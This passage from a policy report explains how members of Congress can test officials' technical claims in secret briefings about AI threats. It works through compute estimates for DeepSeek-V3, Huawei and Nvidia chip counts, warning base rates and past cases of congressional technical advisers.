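The other method starts from the model and needs no information about chips:

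training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes both methods and uses the same ratio, in which a full training step takes three times as many operations as the prediction alone.

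The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include a hardware method and a model-based one. The two need different inputs, so each can be used to check the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing their results as a way to verify what a company declares.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model is old by 2026 standards but still a good example, because DeepSeek published far more about its training than most leading developers do.

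DeepSeek (2024) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation needs the 37 billion, since only those parameters do any work on a given token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold.

DeepSeek also reports that this stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. To do 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to average about 340 trillion a second. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but about the same arithmetic speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the H100's top speed as roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format DeepSeek used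 for much of the work. The chips therefore averaged about 17 per cent of that speed, or 35 per cent of the top speed with 16-bit numbers, which is half as high. Either figure is believable for a large training run.

The reported duration fits too. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 of these chips, which would take about 54 days to supply 2.664 million chip-hours, and the company says this stage took less than two months.

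The comparison can catch serious mistakes. If an official used all 671 billion parameters by accident, the answer would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times too high and well over the European threshold. But each chip would have had to run at three times its top speed to do that much work in the reported hours, so the calculation must contain an error.

### What the calculation misses

The check shows that DeepSeek's published numbers are consistent with one another, but all of them came from DeepSeek. A company that understated its tokens and its chip-hours by the same factor would pass the check.

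The numbers also cover only the official training run. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours, including two short later stages, and calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It says this excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. An official who told legislators that a Chinese company had built a leading model for under $6 million would be quoting a real figure, but the legislators could easily mistake it for the cost of the whole project.

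The calculation also cannot reveal undeclared chips. If DeepSeek had trained another model in a second data centre, every number above would be the same. Erben and colleagues treat proving that there are no undeclared runs as a separate problem from verifying declared ones. Their suggestions include protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips, both of which require more than a legislator's own arithmetic.

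Training compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues note that better methods keep producing more capable models from the same compute, and that newer models get some of their ability from extra computation while answering a question. A member who has confirmed that a rival used 10^25 FLOP to train a model therefore still doesn't know whether it can break into a power station's computers.

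The arithmetic is probably more useful in reverse, to estimate the hardware that a claim implies. Suppose officials said that a rival had secretly trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved, this would take about 340,000 H100-class chips running for 100 days. Members could then ask where the rival got so many chips, where it keeps them, and what supplies the electricity.

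### Huawei's chips in 2025

Officials can be badly wrong about how many chips a country has. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House subcommittee that he estimated the Chinese company Huawei's production capacity for its Ascend AI chips at "at or below 200,000" for the year, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He added that the United States should not take comfort from this, because China was catching up quickly.

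Kessler gave his number at an open hearing, so outsiders could compare it with their own. Two much higher figures were already public. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) had reported a forecast from the brokerage Mizuho Securities, and TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) had cited a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) published a detailed estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and called the official figure "significantly off the mark". After the year ended, the market research firm IDC estimated Huawei's shipments for the year, as The Decoder reported in *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

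| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 700,000 | Forecast shipments of Ascend chips |
| *The Wall Street Journal*, by June 2025 | More than 800,000 | Planned deliveries of two Ascend models |
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped over the year |
| IDC, after the year ended | About 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China |

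The outside figures may be less independent than they look. Epoch AI also estimates 800,000 for 2025, but it says it takes its Huawei volumes from other analysts, so its figure adds little to theirs. The outsiders also disagree about which chips Huawei made. Patel and colleagues thought 653,000 of the total were the more powerful 910C, while IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that implies only about 300,000.

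Even so, Huawei would probably have about four times as many chips as Kessler's number suggested. A likely reason is that Huawei had a stockpile. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of US export controls, and that its output would have been much lower without them. If Kessler was counting only what Chinese factories could make, his figure was less wrong than it appears, but most listeners would have been thinking of Huawei's total supply.

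According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that Huawei had stockpiled more than two million TSMC dies. A member who had read the news could have asked Kessler, without any knowledge of engineering, whether his figure of 200,000 included chips that Huawei was finishing with foreign parts.

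A count of chips is also a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are so much faster that Huawei's output would amount to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. An official could make Huawei sound like a serious rival by citing chip counts, or negligible by citing computing power, without misstating either figure.

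Officials have argued both that China is being held back and that it is catching up. In June 2025, according to TrendForce, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's figure of 200,000 advanced chips served as evidence that export controls were slowing China down. McGuire, who thinks Huawei is falling behind, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the administration decided in December to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a weak company can improve, but a member of Congress who had kept a note of the June figure would have had good reason to ask what had changed in six months.

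### The missing Nvidia chips

China also gets smuggled chips, which are harder to count. Much of the concern in 2026 was about Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious but does not prove smuggling, since the chips could be in a warehouse or at an unlisted site. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

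On 24 November 2026 the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave congressional aides a classified briefing. Most public information about it comes from press reports summarised in *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026). The briefing was mainly about Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who had reportedly had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Those briefed included staff of both intelligence committees and, according to Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026), aides to the leaders of both chambers. Rockefeller had not been able to consult such people in 2003.

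The officials told the aides that they "still do not fully understand" Alice Huang's role, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Political Wire. Officials also reportedly disagreed about whether she could be called a spy or whether her ties to Chinese intelligence were "more circumstantial". This was much more useful to the aides than a confident guess, because it showed that the agencies did not have the answer and so gave the aides no reason to think rewording the question would produce one.

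The briefing still left out the agencies' most sensitive information and a classified memo about the relationship between the two Huangs. The aides knew the memo existed and asked for a copy. They did not need an engineer to do that, and an engineer could not have told them what Alice Huang's role was. Counting Megaspeed's chips is a separate problem that people with shipping records and access to the data centres could make progress on.

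Congress did not get a count of diverted chips the following week either. After Jensen Huang spent 11 hours with House members on 1 December, a Democratic lawmaker said Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China, according to AFP's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) wrote that the number of diverted chips was the most important thing for the hearings to establish, and that Huang "could not, or would not" provide it. McGuire argued that investigators would have to work with Nvidia and all its customers to trace how many chips went to which data centres.

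That will be slow. In July, Kessler told another House hearing that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The bureau had 299 enforcement positions, and only 25 enforcement officials worked overseas.

An estimate for all smuggling is much less certain than a count at one company. Epoch AI added up the public allegations and got chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The true total would be about 375,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80 per cent of the smuggling, and three million if they have found 10 per cent. Epoch AI discounted doubtful allegations, added evidence from the resale market inside China, and arrived at 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI says the available evidence does not establish what share of the smuggling has been discovered, which is the main reason the range is so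 wide. A briefer who gave members only the middle figure would be hiding how uncertain it is, which they need to know to judge the claim.

### What "imminent" means

When officials warn that an AI-assisted attack is imminent, they are claiming that someone has the capability, intends to use it, and will do so soon. A rival may have plenty of chips and a capable model but no plans to attack anyone.

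Claims about capability, intent and timing rest on different evidence. Tests of a model, or estimates of its training compute, help establish capability. Evidence of intent usually has to come from intercepted messages, informants or past behaviour. Evidence of timing includes an intruder gaining access to a particular network, or orders with a date on them. An AI engineer can help a great deal in judging capability, somewhat in judging timing (for example, by estimating how long an attack would take to prepare), and hardly at all in judging intent.

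A briefer can easily present strong evidence of capability as though it supported all three claims. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models cited a risk of use by foreign militaries, but no public evidence showed that any military was about to use them. On 2 December, according to McGuire, the NSA and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI were putting current systems at risk. That advice is sensible even if nobody is planning an attack, so it should not much raise a member's estimate of the chance of an attack next week. Claims about capability can also be wrong, as they were with Iraq's weapons.

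Doubt accumulates quickly when a warning depends on several uncertain judgements. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials are 90 per cent sure that a hostile group has a dangerous model. If it does, they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the group intends to use it against the United States and, if so, a 30 per cent chance that it will act within a month. The chance of an attack within the month is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14 per cent. A member who heard only that officials had "high confidence" in the group's capability might have guessed a figure several times higher.

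### How often a warning is right

A warning can also be unreliable even when the method behind it seems accurate. The following numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real agency.

Suppose analysts look at 1,000 suspicious cases, of which 5 per cent are real threats. Their method catches 90 per cent of the real threats and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless cases.

| | Real threats | Harmless cases | Total |
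|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Warnings | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No warning | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings, or about 32 per cent, are right. An official could truthfully tell members that the method catches nine out of ten threats, and most members would probably assume that a warning was about 90 per cent likely to be right.

The result depends heavily on how rare real threats are. If 1 per cent of the cases were real, about 8 per cent of the same method's warnings would be right. Nobody has enough past cases to know what proportion are real for AI-assisted attacks large enough to justify a secret emergency action. Members should therefore ask how many similar cases the analysts looked at and how many turned out to be harmless.

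A second method helps if its mistakes are independent of the first method's. If analysts put the 140 warnings through another test with the same accuracy, it would confirm about 41 of the real threats and 10 of the harmless cases, so a confirmed warning would be right about 81 per cent of the time. But if both methods rely on the same informant, the second adds almost nothing. Similarly, Epoch AI's figure for Huawei does not separately confirm the analysts' estimates it draws on.

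A 32 per cent chance of harm can still justify a precaution. If the precaution would certainly prevent the harm, it is worth taking on average whenever the harm would be more than about three times as bad as the precaution's own effects. Asking a power company to install an urgent security update would easily meet that standard. Breaking into a foreign data centre might not, particularly if it could start a conflict.

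### The outages of November 2026

Even after a system fails, it can be hard to tell whether it was attacked. Within about a week in mid-November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the NSA. AI models had become very good at finding software flaws, and social media filled with conspiracy theories. A briefer could have used these facts to make a persuasive case that the country was under attack.

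*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft, for instance, partly blamed a failure during a recent server upgrade.

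AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI tools had found, and a hurried repair can break something else. Someone who blamed AI for an outage could therefore be partly right even if there was no attack.

A real attack also occurred that month. The Associated Press first published the story by Grantham-Philips and colleagues on 19 November, and the 25 November version added that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. A member who had decided that all of November's trouble was accidental would therefore also have been wrong.

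Five failures in a week were a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of an attack. If, for illustration, outages this noticeable happened independently and averaged one a week, a week with five or more would still occur about once every five years. The rush to install security updates could also have caused several failures at once.

Engineers investigating a failure usually start with what changed just before it. If the failure began minutes after an update and stopped when they removed the update, the update is the likely cause, and they can often establish this in hours. Ruling out an intruder takes longer because they have to search the system's records for unexplained logins or altered files, and a skilled intruder may have erased that evidence or disguised the damage as a fault. When an official says early on that there is no indication of an attack, members should ask how much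 of that search is finished.

### What members could test, and how fast

The times below are rough judgements. They assume that the member has an engineer to help and that whoever holds the evidence cooperates.

| Claim | How to test it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model took a certain amount of compute to train | Compare parameters and tokens with chip-hours | Hours, if the inputs are available |
| A model can do a particular dangerous task | Give it the task | Hours to days, with access to the model |
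| A faulty update caused an outage | Compare the timing, then remove the update | Hours to days |
| No intruder was involved | Search the system's records | Weeks, and some doubt may remain |
| Chips are missing from a data centre | Compare shipping records with a physical count | Weeks |
| A rival made a certain number of chips this year | Compare several independent estimates | Weeks for a rough check, a year or more for good evidence |
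| A rival has no undeclared chips or training runs | No complete test | Never with certainty |
| Someone intends to attack | Read the original intelligence and ask who disagrees | Days to judge the evidence, but the intention may change |
| An attack will happen soon | Wait | Not before the decision |

In an emergency, members can test the claims about technology soonest, but they can't test the claim that an attack is imminent. They can still ask officials what early signs they would expect if the threat is real. If an attack is a week away, there may be some sign of it within two days, such as an attempt to enter the target network. If a precaution can safely wait that long, members will know more by then.

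### A record of past warnings

Setting predictions beside outcomes would help with warnings, as it would with the Pentagon's ratings of its cyber operations. For each warning, a useful record would give:

- the date and the exact claim, in the words officials used
- how likely they thought it was, as a percentage
- the date by which it should have happened
- what the government did in response
- what happened in the end

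The date matters because a warning of an attack "soon" can never be proved wrong, and the percentage because people understand words like "likely" very differently.

The record should also include attacks that nobody warned about. Otherwise an agency could improve its score by warning only when it was almost certain, even if it missed most real threats.

A short record can separate good forecasters from bad ones only roughly. If each warning had a 32 per cent chance of being right, about six out of 20 would come true, but luck could easily make it three or nine. Twenty warnings are therefore enough to distinguish this method from one that is right 80 per cent of the time, but not from one that is right 45 per cent. Warnings of major AI attacks should be rare, so it could take many years to collect even 20. Predictions about chip production, model releases and smaller intrusions would accumulate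 faster, and Kessler's figure for Huawei would have been a good early entry.

Warnings are harder to score when the government acts on them. If officials warn of an attack, the government disrupts the group, and nothing happens, the warning may have been right or there may never have been a plan. Counting all such cases as false alarms would be unfair to the agency, but if they all counted as successes, it could claim credit for stopping attacks that nobody had planned. It would be better to put these cases in a separate category and look afterwards for other evidence of whether an attack was planned, such as attack code on seized computers.

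## What cleared technical advisers have changed in the past

Some legislators have had their own engineers to test what officials told them. People who hold the fourth view think the notified group needs the same help. They accept that most members cannot judge a technical claim alone, but think a member can judge one well with an expert who works for the legislature and can examine the evidence behind the briefing. Even critics of Congress's past advisers tend to accept the need for them. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a hostile account for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Michael Warner agreed that Congress needs analyses "independent of those produced by industry, lobbies, and the executive branch".

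As far as the public knows, none of the advisers in the cases below attended a restricted briefing. The cases are therefore better evidence of what experts can find out than of whether they could work under the Gang of Eight's rules.

### Beam weapons in space

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a research programme with the ultimate goal of "eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Congress had to decide how much to spend on weapons that mostly had not been built, and much of the research was secret.

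Congress had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had set up in 1972. By 1984 the office had a permanent staff of about 145, including around 100 scientists, engineers, doctors and lawyers. Twelve legislators, divided evenly by party and chamber, supervised it. The office hired a former employee, the physicist Ashton Carter, to examine the new weapons. (He became defence secretary in 2015.)

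Carter wrote in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) that he had "full access to classified information". According to Michael Warner, Carter had a higher clearance than all but a handful of committee staff, which let him attend briefings on the designs of specific nuclear weapons. He spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where scientists briefed him on Excalibur, an X-ray laser to be powered by a nuclear explosion.

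The beam weapons would have attacked Soviet missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are burning. A missile is easy to see then, and one hit destroys all its warheads, which might number ten on a large missile. After the boost phase, a defence has to deal with each warhead separately, perhaps among many decoys. But a boost-phase defence has only those few minutes to act, and it has to operate from space.

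Carter's argument depended heavily on how short the boost phase could become. The MX, a new American missile, burned for about three minutes, to an altitude of about 200 kilometres. The Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had found that designers could build a missile about the size of the MX that burned out in less than a minute, if they gave up a quarter of its payload. It would burn out at 80 to 90 kilometres, too deep in the atmosphere for some kinds of beam to reach.

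Suppose a laser satellite needs five seconds to destroy each missile. It could destroy 36 in three minutes but only ten in 50 seconds, so the defender would need between three and four times as many satellites within range.

Faster missiles would cost the attacker money too. Carter put the price of small, single-warhead missiles at $10 million to $15 million each, two to three times the MX's cost per warhead. But the Soviet Union could build them with existing technology, whereas nobody had yet built beam weapons of the required power, even in a laboratory.

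Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of national policy. He did not reject weaker defences, such as one to protect American missile silos, since their value depended on both engineering and contested ideas about nuclear strategy.

Carter's clearance contributed less to this argument than one might expect. He wrote that he could give "a fully adequate picture" without secret details, because the weapons relied on well-known physics and the designs were still too vague for the details to matter. But he could not have known this without seeing the secret work. If an uncleared physicist had made the same argument, officials could have replied that secret research had already solved the problem.

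### The Pentagon's demand

Senator Larry Pressler released the paper on 24 April 1984, the day before a Senate hearing on the subject. On 4 June Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked the office to withdraw it. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions".

The office's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it, and it stayed in print.

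Michael Warner objected that the reviewers were all unsympathetic to missile defence. They were also not fully independent, since Kent was among those Carter thanked for their help. But Kent and Perry had both held senior defence posts, so Gibbons had not simply picked anti-nuclear campaigners. Warner's article lists three groups that had criticised the paper on technical grounds, including scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, but it does not explain any of the errors they found. A senator choosing between Taft and Carter would have needed to see each of those errors alongside Carter's answer.

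Warner's complaint about security is more convincing. Two weeks before publication, an Army official told Carter and his programme director that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the SDI office. By Warner's account, they published it without clearance from either body. He does not show that the paper revealed an important secret, and the FBI did not investigate. Still, agencies will share less with an adviser they think is careless. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Pentagon began drafting a standard clearance procedure.

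Newspapers and politicians also cited the paper as Congress's official verdict on Star Wars, but Gibbons's board of legislators never reviewed it. The paper cost $29,700, which was $300 less than the amount he could spend without asking the board.

### Software without a full test

Congress then used its spending law for the 1986 fiscal year to order a much larger study. The office was to have access to classified information and examine whether the SDI was feasible and could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology. An accompanying report extended the study to the software.

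The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) is the public version of that study. The advisory panel included executives from defence companies, scientists from the weapons laboratories and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had become a prominent critic of the programme. The programme's chief scientist attended as an observer.

By then the programme had postponed the beam weapons. Its proposed first phase would use thousands of ground-launched interceptors and hundreds of satellites, each carrying about ten small rockets that would collide with Soviet missiles. The office estimated that this might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. It thought beam weapons might follow between 2005 and 2015, on very optimistic assumptions.

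The software was harder to judge. Within minutes it would have to recognise an attack, track a great many objects, choose targets and pass orders between satellites. Engineers usually make very large programs dependable by running them and correcting the faults that appear, as they had with the long-distance telephone network. Nobody could test this software in a full nuclear attack, and a simulated attack would include only the enemy tactics its designers had thought of.

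The office concluded that there was a significant chance of "a catastrophic failure" the first time the system was used in a real war. It defined such a failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance. Programme officials answered that they could test the software adequately, and that the United States had deployed other systems, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defences, without complete tests. The office thought Aegis was too different from a full-scale missile defence to be a reliable guide.

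A legislator could not settle this dispute, but could see from the exchange that both sides accepted that no test would be complete and disagreed about how much confidence the possible tests would justify. A member with no knowledge of programming could then have asked officials which tests they planned and what result would make them give up.

The office also noticed that neither the programme's staff nor its contractors had seriously examined what would happen if both countries had similar defences in space. Their studies assumed that American technology would stay ahead. If it didn't, each country might gain a great deal by attacking the other's satellites first. Officials could have given a member a long and accurate briefing on how the satellites would survive an attack without mentioning this gap.

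### The missing chapters

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress the classified version of its report at the end of August 1987, but the public version did not appear until the following May. The Pentagon cleared most of the text after the SDI organisation helped to revise it, but refused to clear the last three chapters, which covered ways an enemy could defeat the system. The office printed those chapters' tables of contents and main conclusions, and complained that the refusal "stifles rational public debate".

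Congress already had the classified version of the analysis, but the refusal stopped outside engineers from checking the office's reasoning, which might have had its own mistakes.

The office also limited the 1988 study by choosing not to seek the intelligence agencies' official judgements of what the Soviet Union would do. It asked instead what countermeasures were technically possible, which engineers are much better placed to answer. Its staff could talk to intelligence analysts, and in a letter the office thanked the CIA for a meeting about anti-satellite weapons (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984).

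It is hard to show that any of this changed a decision about missile defence. Before the 1988 report appeared, Congress was already giving the programme much less than its planned experiments required. The United States never deployed the proposed first phase, but the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed the main reason for it.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding. Republicans had won both chambers the previous year and wanted to cut Congress's own budget as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Critics also said that the office's reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work. Missile defence was probably a minor reason for the closure, although Senator Ted Stevens had warned in 1984 that such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

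Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the 1972 law that created it, so reviving the office would mainly require funding. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law did not include the money. That year the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

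### The Senate committee's own panel

Two years after the office closed, the Senate Intelligence Committee created a Technical Advisory Group. The committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1999 for the Intelligence Activities* (1998) describes it as 22 private-sector experts, many of whom had never worked for an intelligence agency. In 2001 the committee described members from both government and industry, many with long intelligence experience. They were volunteers whose skills ranged from software and telecommunications to satellites and chemical engineering.

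In 1998 the group studied the NSA's current and planned operations and its research. It found that the agency had put off modernisation for years to meet daily demands for intelligence, and no longer had the technology or the people to maintain even its existing performance. The committee called these conclusions "extremely disturbing". A senator could easily have missed the problem, because an agency in this position can keep producing useful reports for some time.

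The committee made rebuilding the NSA its top priority, and its budget recommendations for 2000 and 2001 moved money to the agency from other programmes. This is the clearest case here of technical advisers changing what American legislators did, although the advisers were not the only influence. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, had started his own reforms in November 1999, and a computer failure at the agency two months later strengthened the argument for them.

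The group had some influence elsewhere. After it reported that the CIA's spies were slow to adopt new technology, the agency made what the committee called "key changes". The committee also put more money into measurement and signature intelligence, which identifies weapons and other objects from physical traces such as heat or radiation. The group also warned that the agencies could not process all the satellite pictures they planned to collect, but the committee reported that serious problems remained.

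The group has a weaker record of judging solutions. In the spring of 2000 it reviewed the NSA again and was optimistic about Hayden's reforms, which came to include Trailblazer, the project whose failure Diane Roark predicted. The committee's public summary does not mention Trailblazer, so the group may not have examined it. But it is easier to recognise that an agency has neglected its computers than to predict whether an expensive replacement will work.

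The Senate committee created the group, so the committee's leaders can decide how much to use it and could appoint another like it without a new law.

### Whether software could replace bulk collection

In January 2014, after the Snowden leaks, President Obama asked his intelligence director whether new software could help the agencies collect only the information they needed, instead of collecting in bulk. The director's office passed the question to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study began in June 2014, and the National Research Council published the answer, *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence*, in January 2015.

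The experts concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection, mainly because bulk collection preserves information about the past. The National Research Council gives the example of a country that unexpectedly tests a nuclear weapon. Analysts would want to know whom its scientists had talked to over the previous years, but targeted collection starts only once an agency knows whom to target, and software cannot recover earlier communications that were never collected.

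The panel did think software could make targeted collection more effective and limit what analysts did with bulk data. R&D World's *Surveillance* (2015) lists automated systems that isolate the data, restrict searches and log them for auditors.

The panel had answered a narrow question, but some coverage made the answer sound broader. The headline of Associated Press' *Science panel* (2015) included "no alternative to bulk collection" but omitted the words "software" and "fully". A legislator who saw only the headline could have thought scientists had declared the NSA's programmes necessary. A year earlier, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had found that the phone records had not changed the outcome of any investigation into a threat to the United States. Both findings can be right, because an archive may be irreplaceable and still rarely help investigations.

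In June 2015 Congress voted to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The telephone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court's approval to search them. This was compatible with the panel's reasoning, since the companies kept records of past calls anyway. It is unclear whether the study influenced the vote. The panel was answering a question from the executive branch, and members of Congress might have asked a different one, such as how often the NSA had needed old records that the companies no longer held.

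### Britain's review of bulk powers

British legislators asked for a more direct test in 2016, when Parliament was considering a bill that covered four powers to collect data in bulk, all reserved to the intelligence agencies. The government ordered an independent review of the case for these powers at the opposition's request, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (2016).

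The reviewer was David Anderson, a barrister who already monitored the UK's terrorism laws. He chose his own security-cleared team, and the government said afterwards that the agencies had given him all the access he needed. His team studied about 60 cases in which the agencies said the powers had helped, and considered whether other methods could have achieved the same results. They read the intelligence reports behind the cases and internal documents in which agency staff assessed the powers' limitations. Those documents were a useful check because an agency choosing cases for a reviewer will naturally pick ones that make its powers look useful.

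Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the four powers. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) describes the case for the fourth, bulk equipment interference (hacking into many devices at once), as "distinct (though not yet proven)". Anderson (2016) noted in *Report of Bulk Powers Review, August 2016* that the government published the whole report without deletions or a secret annex.

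Watts (2016) reported in *UK terror-law watchdog has given a green light to powers for spy* that Anderson's review allowed Prime Minister Theresa May to go ahead with the bill. Parliament passed it that November with all four powers, including the unproven one. The new law also created a standing panel to advise on changes in technology, which was Anderson's only major recommendation. He wanted its members to be independent academics and industry experts with security clearances.

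Liberty (2021), a civil liberties group, criticised the choice of reviewers. Security clearance could take six months, far longer than the review, so Anderson could pick only people who were already cleared, and many of them had ties to the state. His technical adviser, Robert Nowill, had been director of technology and engineering at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, according to Professional Security. Such a person knows which documents to ask for and may spot an exaggeration that an outsider would miss, but may also find it natural for GCHQ to have the powers it wants. The verdict of "not yet proven" is some evidence that the team did not simply defer to the agencies.

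Liberty also complained that the review had not tested whether the powers were necessary. Anderson's team did look at alternatives, which is part of that question. The other part, whether the benefits justified the intrusion, was a political judgement for Parliament.

### Six members and an uncleared expert

The House members who met the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in January 2014 had no adviser like Nowill. In *Today I Briefed Congress on the NSA*, Schneier (2014) wrote that Representative Zoe Lofgren invited him and that he spent an hour in a closed room with six members and no staff.

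The members wanted to hear about top secret documents that newspapers had not published, so Schneier suggested meeting in a secure room. But he lacked the clearance to enter one, so they used an ordinary room. Emptywheel pointed out that one of the six members, Mike Thompson, sat on the House Intelligence Committee. So even a member with official access to the NSA's briefings thought it worth hearing from an outsider.

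Schneier did not publish what he told the members, and nobody has shown that it improved their judgement. He knew only what was in the documents Snowden took, and no one from the NSA was there to correct him if he misread one. A cleared adviser working for the House could have asked the agency for the original documents and its explanation of them, then discussed both with members in a secure room.

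### When legislators acted on the advice

An adviser can be right and have no effect, as Roark found when she warned her committee's leaders about the NSA's missing safeguards. The most influential advisers were helping people who had a decision to make and the power to make it. The Senate committee was writing its annual budget recommendations when it acted on the Technical Advisory Group's findings. Anderson reported while Parliament was still considering the bill, which the government wanted passed.

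A good adviser might help a member of the Gang of Eight see that a claim is doubtful, but the member would still have only the weak options that Rockefeller had in 2003.

The time advisers need is a more serious difficulty. The National Academies took about seven months. The classified missile defence study took about 20 months, and the public version took another eight. Anderson's team was faster because its members already had clearances, but it still took weeks. A legislator who hears about an operation the night before it starts cannot wait even that long for technical advice.

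Only part of that time went on checking claims. Most of the last eight months of the missile defence study went on arguing over what the public could read, which would not matter in a secret briefing. Experts can answer quickly when they already know the system, as Roark did with Trailblazer. Schneier needed only an hour with the six members because he had already read the Snowden documents.

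## What advisers would need to check a claim during an AI emergency

If the president took secret action over a dangerous AI model, most of the engineers who already knew the evidence would work for the company that built the model or for the NSA.

### Who holds the evidence now

President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary programme around it. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules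 out compulsory licensing and does not provide for telling Congress the results.

Developers may not learn the results either, because officials share them only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected to "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The administration said it had finished the programme's framework by the August deadline. It would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft and sent in edits (Fortune, 2026). The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked officials in a letter how much influence the industry had had on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

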